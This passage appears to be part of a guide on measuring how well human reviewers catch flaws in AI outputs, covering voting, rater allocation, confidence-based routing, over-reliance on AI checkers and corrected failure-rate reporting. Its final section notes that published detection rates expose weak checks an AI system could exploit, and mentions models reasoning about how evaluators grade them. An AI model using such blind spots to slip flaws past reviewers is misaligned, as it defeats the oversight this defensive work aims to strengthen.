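The voting rule could also change if missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose five independent reviewers each catch 40% of flawed outputs and wrongly reject 3% of sound ones. A majority vote catches 32% of the flaws. If any one reviewer can block an output, the group catches 92%, but it also blocks 14% of the sound outputs. When flaws are rare, most of the blocked outputs will be sound, so someone needs time to recheck them.

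Shared errors reduce the gains from majority voting even when each reviewer is right 80% of the time. Suppose that every reviewer misjudges the same 15% of outputs, and that each is right 94% of the time on the rest. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, but adding votes can't raise the majority's accuracy above 85%.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shortfall when people recruited online checked facts in AI-written sentences. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority would be right about 90% of the time if errors were independent. The paper reports a majority accuracy of 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix.

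Differences in difficulty could produce such a gap even if the raters' errors were otherwise independent. If raters are right 90% of the time on 70% of sentences and 40% of the time on the others, their average accuracy is 75%, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time. The extra votes raise accuracy on the easier sentences but lower it on the hard ones. An organisation that could tell the two groups apart would collect extra votes only on the easier sentences and find another way to check the rest.

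### Choosing the numbers of raters and tasks

When the aim is to score a whole AI system, the organisation also has to choose between more outputs and more raters per output. Generalizability theory is a branch of psychometrics that deals with this choice. Researchers first estimate how much each source of variation contributes to the scores, then predict how reliable other designs would be. The formula that Stanford AIMS Lab gives for comparing systems is, in words,

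reliability = *S* / (*S* + *T*/*n*ₜ + *R*/*n*ᵣ + *E*/(*n*ₜ*n*ᵣ))

Here *S* is the variance due to real differences between the systems, and *n*ₜ and *n*ᵣ are the numbers of tasks and raters. *T* measures how much the systems' relative standing changes from task to task, *R* measures how much it changes from rater to rater, and *E* covers everything else. Adding tasks helps most when *T* is large, and adding raters helps most when *R* is large.

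In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two human raters and seven AI models score 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese, each of whom had written two stories and two email replies. With two tasks of each type and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Reaching 0.80 required four tasks of each type with one human rater but only two tasks of each type with two human raters, and adding a third rater helped little.

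Both designs that reach the target use eight scores per student. The table compares them with a third eight-score design, calculated from the variances Song and colleagues report for human raters.

| Essays per student | Raters per essay | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |

A school might choose four essays and two raters to save the students' time. Another output from an AI system costs almost nothing to generate, so if the system's scores vary the way students' scores do, one rater per output is the better starting point. Some outputs would still need a second rater to show which raters are strict and which are lenient.

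Agreement between raters would not have shown how much a student's score depended on the task. The two human raters' scores on the same task had a correlation of about 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails. But one rater's score on one task had a reliability of only 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails as a measure of how the student would do on other tasks of that type.

One person and two AI raters were more reliable than three AI raters. For the email replies, adding a second AI rater to one person and one AI rater made the scores less reliable, because it raised the weight of the AI scores from a half to two thirds. These estimates are rough because there were only two human raters and 30 students.

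Research on AI evaluation gives conflicting advice about whether to rate more items or collect more ratings on each one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of ratings, comparisons between two models could be more reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters rises when the analysis tracks each rater's habits across items. On one measure, the best number rose from 9 to 20 for a dataset about toxic language and from 40 to 100 for another dataset.

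These findings can all be right, because people disagree much more about some material than other material. An organisation should therefore run a small pilot to find out whether its scores vary more between tasks or between raters. High reliability does not mean the scores are correct.

### Sending more labels where answers vary more

An organisation may also want to measure several kinds of output at once, such as the share of code changes and the share of summaries that contain a flaw. Giving each kind the same number of labels is simple but wasteful if some are much more predictable than others. A rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, in its version for unequal costs, is

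number of labels ∝ importance × spread / √cost

The *spread* is the standard deviation of the labels within a group, and *importance* is the group's weight in the overall average. For yes-or-no labels, the spread is about 0.1 if 1% of outputs are flawed and 0.4 if 20% are flawed.

Take two equally important groups with these spreads, equal costs and a budget of 500 labels. The rule gives 100 labels to the predictable group and 400 to the other. The variance of the overall average is

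0.5² × (0.1²/100 + 0.4²/400) = 0.000125

An even split of 250 labels each gives a variance of 0.000170, so the rule cuts the variance by about 26%. An even split would need 680 labels in total to match it. However, the rule makes the estimate for the predictable group less precise, raising its standard error from 0.6 to 1 percentage point. If labels in the less predictable group cost four times as much, the rule gives that group twice as many labels as the predictable group, rather than four times as many.

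In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) extend the rule to cases where an AI system predicts the labels. The rule then uses the *residual spread*, the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI predictions. An AI system that is always wrong by the same amount leaves no residual spread, because a few human labels are enough to correct it. They also use the square root of each task's importance, because they want a separate estimate for each task and add up the weighted squared errors. A task that matters four times as much therefore gets twice as many labels.

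Nobody knows the residual spreads in advance, so the method estimates them as it spends the budget. It starts with three human labels per task, then repeatedly buys the next label where the expected reduction in error per unit of cost is largest, with a bonus for tasks whose spread is still uncertain.

They tested it on 68 survey questions that more than 2,000 people had answered, with AI predictions of each person's answers. The residual variance, which is the square of the spread, ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across the questions. To reach the same accuracy, the method needed up to 4.5% fewer human labels than an even split, and up to 6.9% fewer than an even split without AI predictions. In simulations where the questions differed more, it needed up to 22.7% fewer than an even split.

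The saving on real data is modest, and the even split did better below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. With so few labels, the first answers to a yes-or-no question may agree by chance. The method then treats the question as predictable and stops collecting labels for it too early. An organisation with a small budget should probably divide it evenly, unless it already has good evidence that some groups vary much more than others.

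Ye and colleagues acknowledge that human answers are noisy, but treat the average answer as the truth. This is reasonable for a survey of what people think but risky in oversight, because their rule, like residual hardness, gives low priority to flaws that fool everyone. An organisation needs catch rates based on reference answers to direct reviewers' effort to where verdicts are wrong.

### Routing by an AI checker's confidence

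The study by Jain and colleagues, which concerns people checking AI outputs, does have such reference answers. The study's 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the reference answer.

The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave it as its confidence. This measure worked fairly well, as the checker was right more often when its confidence was higher.

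The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, far more often than the people. But on the 280 sentences (15% of the total) where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. When people decided those 280 sentences and the AI checker decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The gain comes from the difference between people's accuracy and the checker's. Sentences that were hard for the checker were also harder for people, but people's accuracy fell less. If it had fallen as far, sending people the sentences the checker was uncertain about would have achieved nothing. A reliability map could supply the missing half of this comparison, which is people's accuracy on each kind of sentence. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, so the gain may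 be somewhat smaller on new ones.

The method also does not correct the AI checker's confident mistakes. The reported figures imply that the checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences that people did not review. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. An organisation that routes by confidence should also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how many are wrong.

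### Which kinds of AI help mislead reviewers

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI checker could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of the checker's work. Each group had about 72 people.

Only one form of help significantly improved accuracy. People who saw the AI checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help. (A figure caption gives 69.3% for the unaided group, which would shrink the gain to four points.) This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong.

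Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the checker was right. But when it was wrong, their odds of answering correctly fell to about half those of people without help. This is a clear sign of over-reliance, and it cancelled out most of the benefit. Showing the verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also misled people, but less severely. In another version, people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. They didn't over-rely on either, but they were no more accurate overall than people without help, perhaps because there was so much to read.

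Paying people for accuracy did not stop those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict from over-relying on it. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their answers were right. Among people without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the checker got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%.

The researchers later collected more ratings with the search results and quotations, so they could use majority votes. They also repeated the experiment when the raters had more practice. The table shows accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when people decided the ones where the AI had low confidence.

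| | Without AI help | With search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| After more practice | 90.3% | 90.5% |

The 91.3% is the best result in the study, but practice may explain much of it. People from the earlier experiments could take part in the round that produced it, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. Once both groups had practised, the benefit almost disappeared. Help that included the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

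Both the routing threshold and the form of help therefore need new tests as reviewers improve. The AI checker in the comparison was also an old model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people might outperform a current system on fewer sentences. Showing sources without a verdict is still a sensible default, because it gives reviewers something to check without telling them what to conclude.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

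When a whole output is too hard or too slow to judge, reviewers may be able to judge part of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan et al., 2026) tested this idea on the peer review of up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The study divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. An AI model scored all ten, and a formula chose three for human judgement.

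An aspect's priority for human review is roughly its relevance to the final score multiplied by the uncertainty that remains once the AI score is known. Reviewers may not need to judge an aspect they care about if the AI scores already track theirs. Predictions of a paper's average review score were nearly as accurate with human judgements on three aspects as with judgements on all ten.

The researchers used an AI model to extract scores for the three aspects from existing reviews, and the reviewers had not been asked to judge those aspects. The target was also reviewers' opinion of the paper, which may differ from its quality. For oversight, an organisation should choose parts that people judge well, such as whether a quotation appears in its source, and measure accuracy on each. It also needs to test the combined verdict, since a flaw may lie in how sound parts fit together.

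Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random sample, which would help to find such flaws. They also recommend asking reviewers for their judgement before showing them the AI model's reasoning. That seems reasonable, although it did not protect the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment.

### Allowing for the stakes

A rule that sends reviewers only to difficult items neglects easy items with grave consequences. The benefit of a review depends on both:

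value of a review = chance of a flaw × chance of catching it × harm prevented − cost of the review

The cost includes the reviewer's time, which a log of review times can help to estimate, and the cost of rejecting sound outputs.

Suppose an AI agent asks to delete some files. One such request in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer would catch 90% of the wrong ones, and each wrong deletion costs £1 million. Reviewing a request is then worth £900 on average, before subtracting the cost of the review. Now suppose that one summary in ten contains a subtle error, a reviewer would catch half of these errors, and each costs £100. Reviewing a summary is worth only £5 on average, but a rule based on difficulty would send the reviewer to the summaries because their errors are harder to catch.

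The value of a review also depends on the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer has become used to approving requests and catches only 5% of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the value of reviewing a deletion falls from £900 to £50. Removing harmless requests from the queue may then prevent more harm than adding a second reviewer who is just as tired of them.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar way to order a queue: multiply the estimated chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and by its impact, then divide by the cost of review. The paper compares this with ranking by the estimated chance of error alone, using 720 constructed answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews.

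Both rankings found about the same number of wrong answers, but ranking by the chance of error left 88.1% of all wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 71.6% for the new ranking, which selected more answers that a reviewer could fix from the available evidence. No people took part, and the benchmark used fixed rules to decide which errors were repairable.

The new ranking has a serious drawback for oversight. It left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to fix. In one run, every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence stayed below the cut-off. The scoring gives no credit for blocking a bad answer that nobody can repair. But an overseer can usefully block a dangerous command without knowing the right one, so the scoring used to rank high-stakes outputs for review should credit blocking as well as repair.

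The table combines difficulty and stakes. The accuracy bands refer to *flawed* outputs only.

| How often reviewers catch the flaw | Limited, reversible harm | Grave or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually (above about 80%) | Let an AI checker decide most cases, and have people review a random sample | Have a person review every output; add a second reviewer who can block it alone |
| Sometimes (about 50–80%) | Send people the cases where they outperform the AI checker, with sources to check | Add experts, tests or smaller judgements; hold the output until they are complete |
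| Rarely (below about 50%) | Spend money on tests instead of extra votes, or accept a known error rate | Do not treat human approval as evidence of safety; require independent proof or do not proceed |

The cut-offs are judgement calls, and an organisation should adjust them based on how much harm a mistake could do. When the potential harm is grave, it should also use the cautious end of each estimate's margin of error. For example, if ten reviewers caught 80% of the flaws in a small test, but the margin of error reaches down to 60%, the output belongs in the middle row. A new kind of output has no estimate, so if it could do grave harm, it should start in the bottom row and move up only after reviewers have been tested on samples with known flaws.

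## Reporting what human judgement could not establish

Many evaluations of AI systems report a failure rate, such as "4% of outputs contained a flaw". When people judged the outputs, this figure is the share they flagged. It leaves out flawed outputs they missed and includes sound outputs they flagged by mistake. An organisation can correct for both errors if it has tested its reviewers. Otherwise it can only give a range, which may be very wide.

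### Correcting a failure rate for reviewers' mistakes

Some flags are correct detections and the rest are false alarms, so

observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this kind of correction for screening tests in 1978. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derived versions of it for AI checkers and for people who check AI outputs, but did not test the correction on human reviewers.

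Suppose reviewers flag 4% of outputs and wrongly flag 2% of sound ones. If they detect 60% of flaws, the true failure rate is 3.4%. If they detect only 20%, it is 11.1%. In the second case, 1,000 outputs include 111 flawed ones. Reviewers catch 22 of these and wrongly flag 18 of the 889 sound outputs, which makes 40 flags.

So the reported 4% is slightly too high in the first case and much too low in the second. If reviewers detected 52% of flaws, their misses and false alarms would cancel out, and the reported figure would be correct by coincidence.

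The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. For 1,000 outputs, an observed rate of 4% has a 95% margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. After correction, the margin is 2.1 points if reviewers detect 60% of flaws and 6.7 points if they detect 20%.

These margins assume that the organisation knows both error rates exactly. If it estimated them from 100 verdicts on flawed outputs and 100 on sound ones, the margin around 11.1% grows to about 16 points. Collecting 2,000 verdicts on sound outputs instead of 100 would reduce it to about 9 points, while collecting 2,000 on flawed outputs would reduce it only to about 15. When flaws are rare, false alarms make up a large share of the flags, so a small error in the false alarm rate has a large effect on the corrected failure rate. A test designed to correct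 a failure rate therefore needs many sound outputs.

The correction is also wrong if flaws in real work are harder to catch than those in the test. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones, as in the earlier training example. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 50%, but if three quarters of real flaws are subtle, the detection rate on real work is 35%. With a true failure rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%, reviewers flag 5.3% of outputs, and the correction estimates a failure rate of 6.9% instead of 10%.

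Choi and colleagues group outputs by the AI system's stated confidence, but their correction assumes that reviewers' error rates are the same in every group. If some groups are harder to judge than others, each group needs its own error rates. The groups must be based on something visible in every output, such as the number of files a code change affects. An organisation cannot group its real work by how subtle the flaws are, because it doesn't know about the flaws that reviewers missed.

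### When the detection rate is unknown

Choi and colleagues distinguish three cases. If reviewers rarely make mistakes, the organisation can report the flagged share as it is. If the organisation has tested its reviewers on outputs with reliable reference answers, it can apply the correction. If it doesn't know their error rates, one verdict per output is not enough to determine the true failure rate without further assumptions.

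In the last case, suppose again that reviewers flag 4% of outputs, and that we know their false alarm rate is 2% but don't know what share of flaws they detect. The share of outputs that are flawed could then be anywhere from about 2%, if reviewers detect every flaw, to 100%, if they detect only 4% of flaws.

Outside evidence can narrow the range. If tests of similar teams suggest a detection rate between 20% and 60%, the true failure rate lies between 3.4% and 11.1%. If the false alarm rate could also be anything from 0 to 3%, the range widens to between 1.8% and 20%. The organisation should report this range and the assumptions behind it. Picking the midpoint would wrongly suggest that the evidence favours that value.

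This range comes from not knowing the reviewers' error rates, so reviewing more outputs would not narrow it much. A report needs to list it separately from the margin of sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Outputs that nobody judged create a similar range. If perfect reviewers examine 500 of 10,000 outputs and find 20 flawed, their verdicts alone allow an overall failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 95.2%, depending on the other 9,500. If the organisation chose the 500 at random, sampling theory narrows this to roughly 2.3% to 5.7%.

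But suppose the reviewers skipped 100 of the 500 outputs because they were too hard to judge. If they found flaws in 5% of the other 400, the failure rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. The skipped outputs are unlikely to be typical, so dropping them from the calculation is risky.

Using an AI checker doesn't avoid these problems, because someone still has to measure the checker's error rates. Choi and colleagues had eight AI models check each other's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels to measure the checker's error rates than to check a random sample of answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a checker that approved every answer would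 have been nearly as accurate.

Errors in the human labels can also make the correction useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed. People catch 50 of them, and an AI checker independently catches 80, with no false alarms from either. When the organisation scores the checker against the human labels, 40 of its correct detections count as false alarms. The correction then gives a failure rate of 5%, the same as the people's undercount, when the true rate is 10%.

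### How human labels limit measured agreement

Many evaluations score an AI system by how often it agrees with human labels. If 90% of the labels on a yes-or-no question are right, a perfect system would disagree with every wrong label and score 90%, while a system that made exactly the same mistakes as the labellers would score 100%.

When responses are scored on a scale and the raters' errors are random, the expected correlation between a perfect judge's scores and the human scores is the square root of the human scores' reliability. In the study of AI responses about mental health by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist's scores had a reliability of 0.269, and the average of three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.525. An AI judge that scored every response at its true quality would therefore have an expected correlation of about 0.52 with one psychiatrist's scores and 0.72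 with the average. A reader who didn't know these limits might conclude that a judge with a correlation of 0.5 was poor.

Some items have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that forcing raters to choose one answer hides cases where they consider more than one reasonable. Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are clearly toxic and another 30% are arguable. Raters who answer "no" when in doubt would report a toxicity rate of 10%, while equally careful raters who answer "yes" when in doubt would report 40%.

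Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. An organisation could then report, for example, that 10% of outputs are clearly toxic and 30% are arguable. They also compared five commercial AI models as judges of toxicity. The judge chosen using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen using their method.

### TASTE and the meaning of a score above the human figure

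AI safety research proposals are particularly hard to judge because nobody can check which is better before the research is done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models predict the preferences of people in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

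Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement was no better afterwards, at 49%. But when Baig and colleagues looked only at revised preferences that researchers reported with strong confidence, agreement was 68%.

They therefore built their benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels on 77% of these.

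The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the other 18 models ranged from 41% to 59%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking is not very reliable.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched only about 4 of the 18 labels where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suggest that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the researchers had been told to ignore. When they hid the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs, so part of the gap comes from models applying a different standard from the researchers.

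The human figure is uncertain too, and could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped. They usually had to calculate it by combining one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A model that scored 85% would beat the 77% figure but would not necessarily be a better judge of research. The 77% is how often one researcher's view matches another's, and it is not an upper limit. If every pair had a right answer, and the labels and the other researchers were independently right equally often, 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would score about 87%.

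A model could also beat individual researchers by predicting what they tend to agree on, without identifying anything they miss. Or it could learn the preferences of particular researchers, since one supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Baig and colleagues found that models given examples often relied on which techniques particular researchers preferred. To show that a model had better judgement, someone would have to carry out both projects in a sample of pairs and compare the results.

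The time people had to judge also matters. In *TASTE*, researchers spent an average of about six minutes judging each proposal alone and four discussing it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion, and had the same doubt about the models, which used little reasoning and could not search the web.

The benchmark deliberately keeps the comparisons on which people are most likely to agree. That makes sense for testing models, but a report on the researchers' judgement should give more prominence to the comparisons the benchmark leaves out, because the researchers could not reliably agree on which proposal was better in most pairs.

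### A report format

A report on an evaluation that relies on human judgement should state:

- who judged the outputs, how long they had and what tools they used
- where the reference answers came from
- how often reviewers detected flaws at each level of difficulty, with margins of error
- how much real work falls outside the range that the test covered
- how many outputs nobody judged

In this invented example, a company wants to know how often its coding agent introduces security flaws. The agent makes 10,000 code changes in three months, and one engineer reviews each.

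| Part of the report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 15 engineers employed by the company, none of them security specialists |
| Time and tools | Up to ten minutes per change, with test results but no AI help |
| Flawed test changes | 120 real mistakes by the current agent, each confirmed with a working attack and judged by five engineers |
| Sound test changes | 1,200 changes in which two outside specialists found no flaw, each judged by one engineer |
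| Share of test verdicts on flawed changes | One third, far more than in ordinary work |
| False alarms | 24 out of 1,200 (2%, margin 1.3–3.0%) |
| Outside the tested range | 400 changes that affected more than 20 files |
| Left unjudged | 100 changes that affected 6–20 files, because the reviewer ran out of time |

The company sorts changes by how many files they affect, which it knows before anyone reviews them. The ranges in brackets are 95% margins for sampling error.

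| Files affected | Changes judged | Flaws detected in the test | Changes flagged in real work | Estimated share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 80% (73–87%) | 4% | 2.6% (1.3–3.8%) |
| 2–5 | 3,000 | 50% (40–60%) | 4% | 4.2% (1.9–6.5%) |
| 6–20 | 1,500 | 25% (17–33%) | 4% | 8.7% (2.6–14.8%) |
| More than 20 | 400 | Not tested | 4% | No estimate |

After correction, the estimated failure rate is more than three times as high for changes to 6–20 files as for changes to one file, although the margins are wide. The raw figures show no difference, because reviewers flagged 4% of changes in every size group.

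Across the three tested groups, about 384 of the 9,500 judged changes (4.0%) are flawed. This matches the raw rate because missed flaws and false alarms happen to cancel out. But reviewers missed about 186 of those flaws, roughly 98 of them in changes to 6–20 files. The company could use these estimates to decide where to add security tests or specialists.

The company has either no detection rate or no verdict for the other 500 changes. The overall failure rate is about 3.8% if none of them is flawed and 8.8% if all of them are. Sampling error widens this range. The company could narrow the range by having specialists examine a random sample of the 500.

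### What law and current practice ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, aimed at reducing the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. It also requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. But it sets no minimum detection rate for overseers. The invented company could measure how well its engineers meet the purpose of such a rule, but it could not use the article to decide whether catching 25% of flaws is good enough.

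Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting an organisation's oversight arrangements. They distinguish people who correct outputs in real time from those who monitor the system over longer periods and those who enforce rules and contracts. Reporting results by difficulty would be most useful to the last two groups. Reviewers who miss a flaw often never find out, so people can see the pattern only by comparing many verdicts with reference answers. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, which a measured detection rate would help to expose.

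Current safety benchmarks often leave out this kind of information. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that passed or failed. Only 34% explicitly stated which risks they covered, and results typically came without margins of error. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results observed frequencies rather than probabilities, and combining them with estimates of how often the tested situations occur in real use. They calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in real-world risk estimated this way.

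Their review covers tests of AI systems, but its advice also applies to tests of reviewers. A detection rate of 80% on small code changes is a frequency observed on a particular test set. An organisation can use it to estimate risk only if it knows how much of its work consists of similar changes.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Developers could use reviewers' detection rates to quantify such a warning. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3% when they detect every failure, but about 1.5% when they detect only a fifth of them.

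### False precision and exposing weak checks

One objection is that these percentages create false precision. The invented estimate of 8.7% depends on a test in which flaws were much more common than in ordinary work. If reviewers catch flaws at half the rate at work that they did in the test, their detection rate for changes to 6–20 files is 12.5% and the estimated failure rate rises to 19%. That is outside the stated margin of 2.6–14.8%, which covers only sampling error.

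This justifies including the 19% in the report, but not going back to the raw 4%. The raw figure also depends on assumptions, because it is right only if reviewers make no mistakes or their mistakes happen to cancel out, and readers can't tell whether either is true. When the correction depends heavily on a guess, the company should give the range in round numbers and leave out the central estimate. It should also choose its difficulty groups before seeing the results, since merging groups afterwards could hide the weakest one.

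A more serious objection is that the report shows people where checks are weak. In the invented example, a dishonest developer trying to slip in a flaw would learn that a reviewer misses it 75% of the time in a change to 6–20 files, compared with 20% in a change to one file. An AI system could also use the report to predict which mistakes were likely to go unnoticed. OpenAI's system card has a section on models that reason about how an evaluator will grade them.

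Keeping the results secret has drawbacks too. The people responsible for oversight could not fix a weakness they didn't know about, and customers might rely on human approval where it means little. A dishonest developer could probably guess that large changes get less careful scrutiny, so withholding the table would give only modest protection.

The company could publish the broad groups and their margins, give the detailed results to auditors and regulators, and keep the test outputs and reviewers' individual mistakes private. The detailed report, like planted errors and audit results, should stay out of the AI systems' training data and away from any agent whose work the reviewers check. If a weakness could lead to grave harm, it makes sense to wait for a fix before publishing even the broad figures, as security researchers often do with software vulnerabilities. Until the weakness is fixed,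 the company should tell anyone relying on the system that human approval is not enough for that kind of output.
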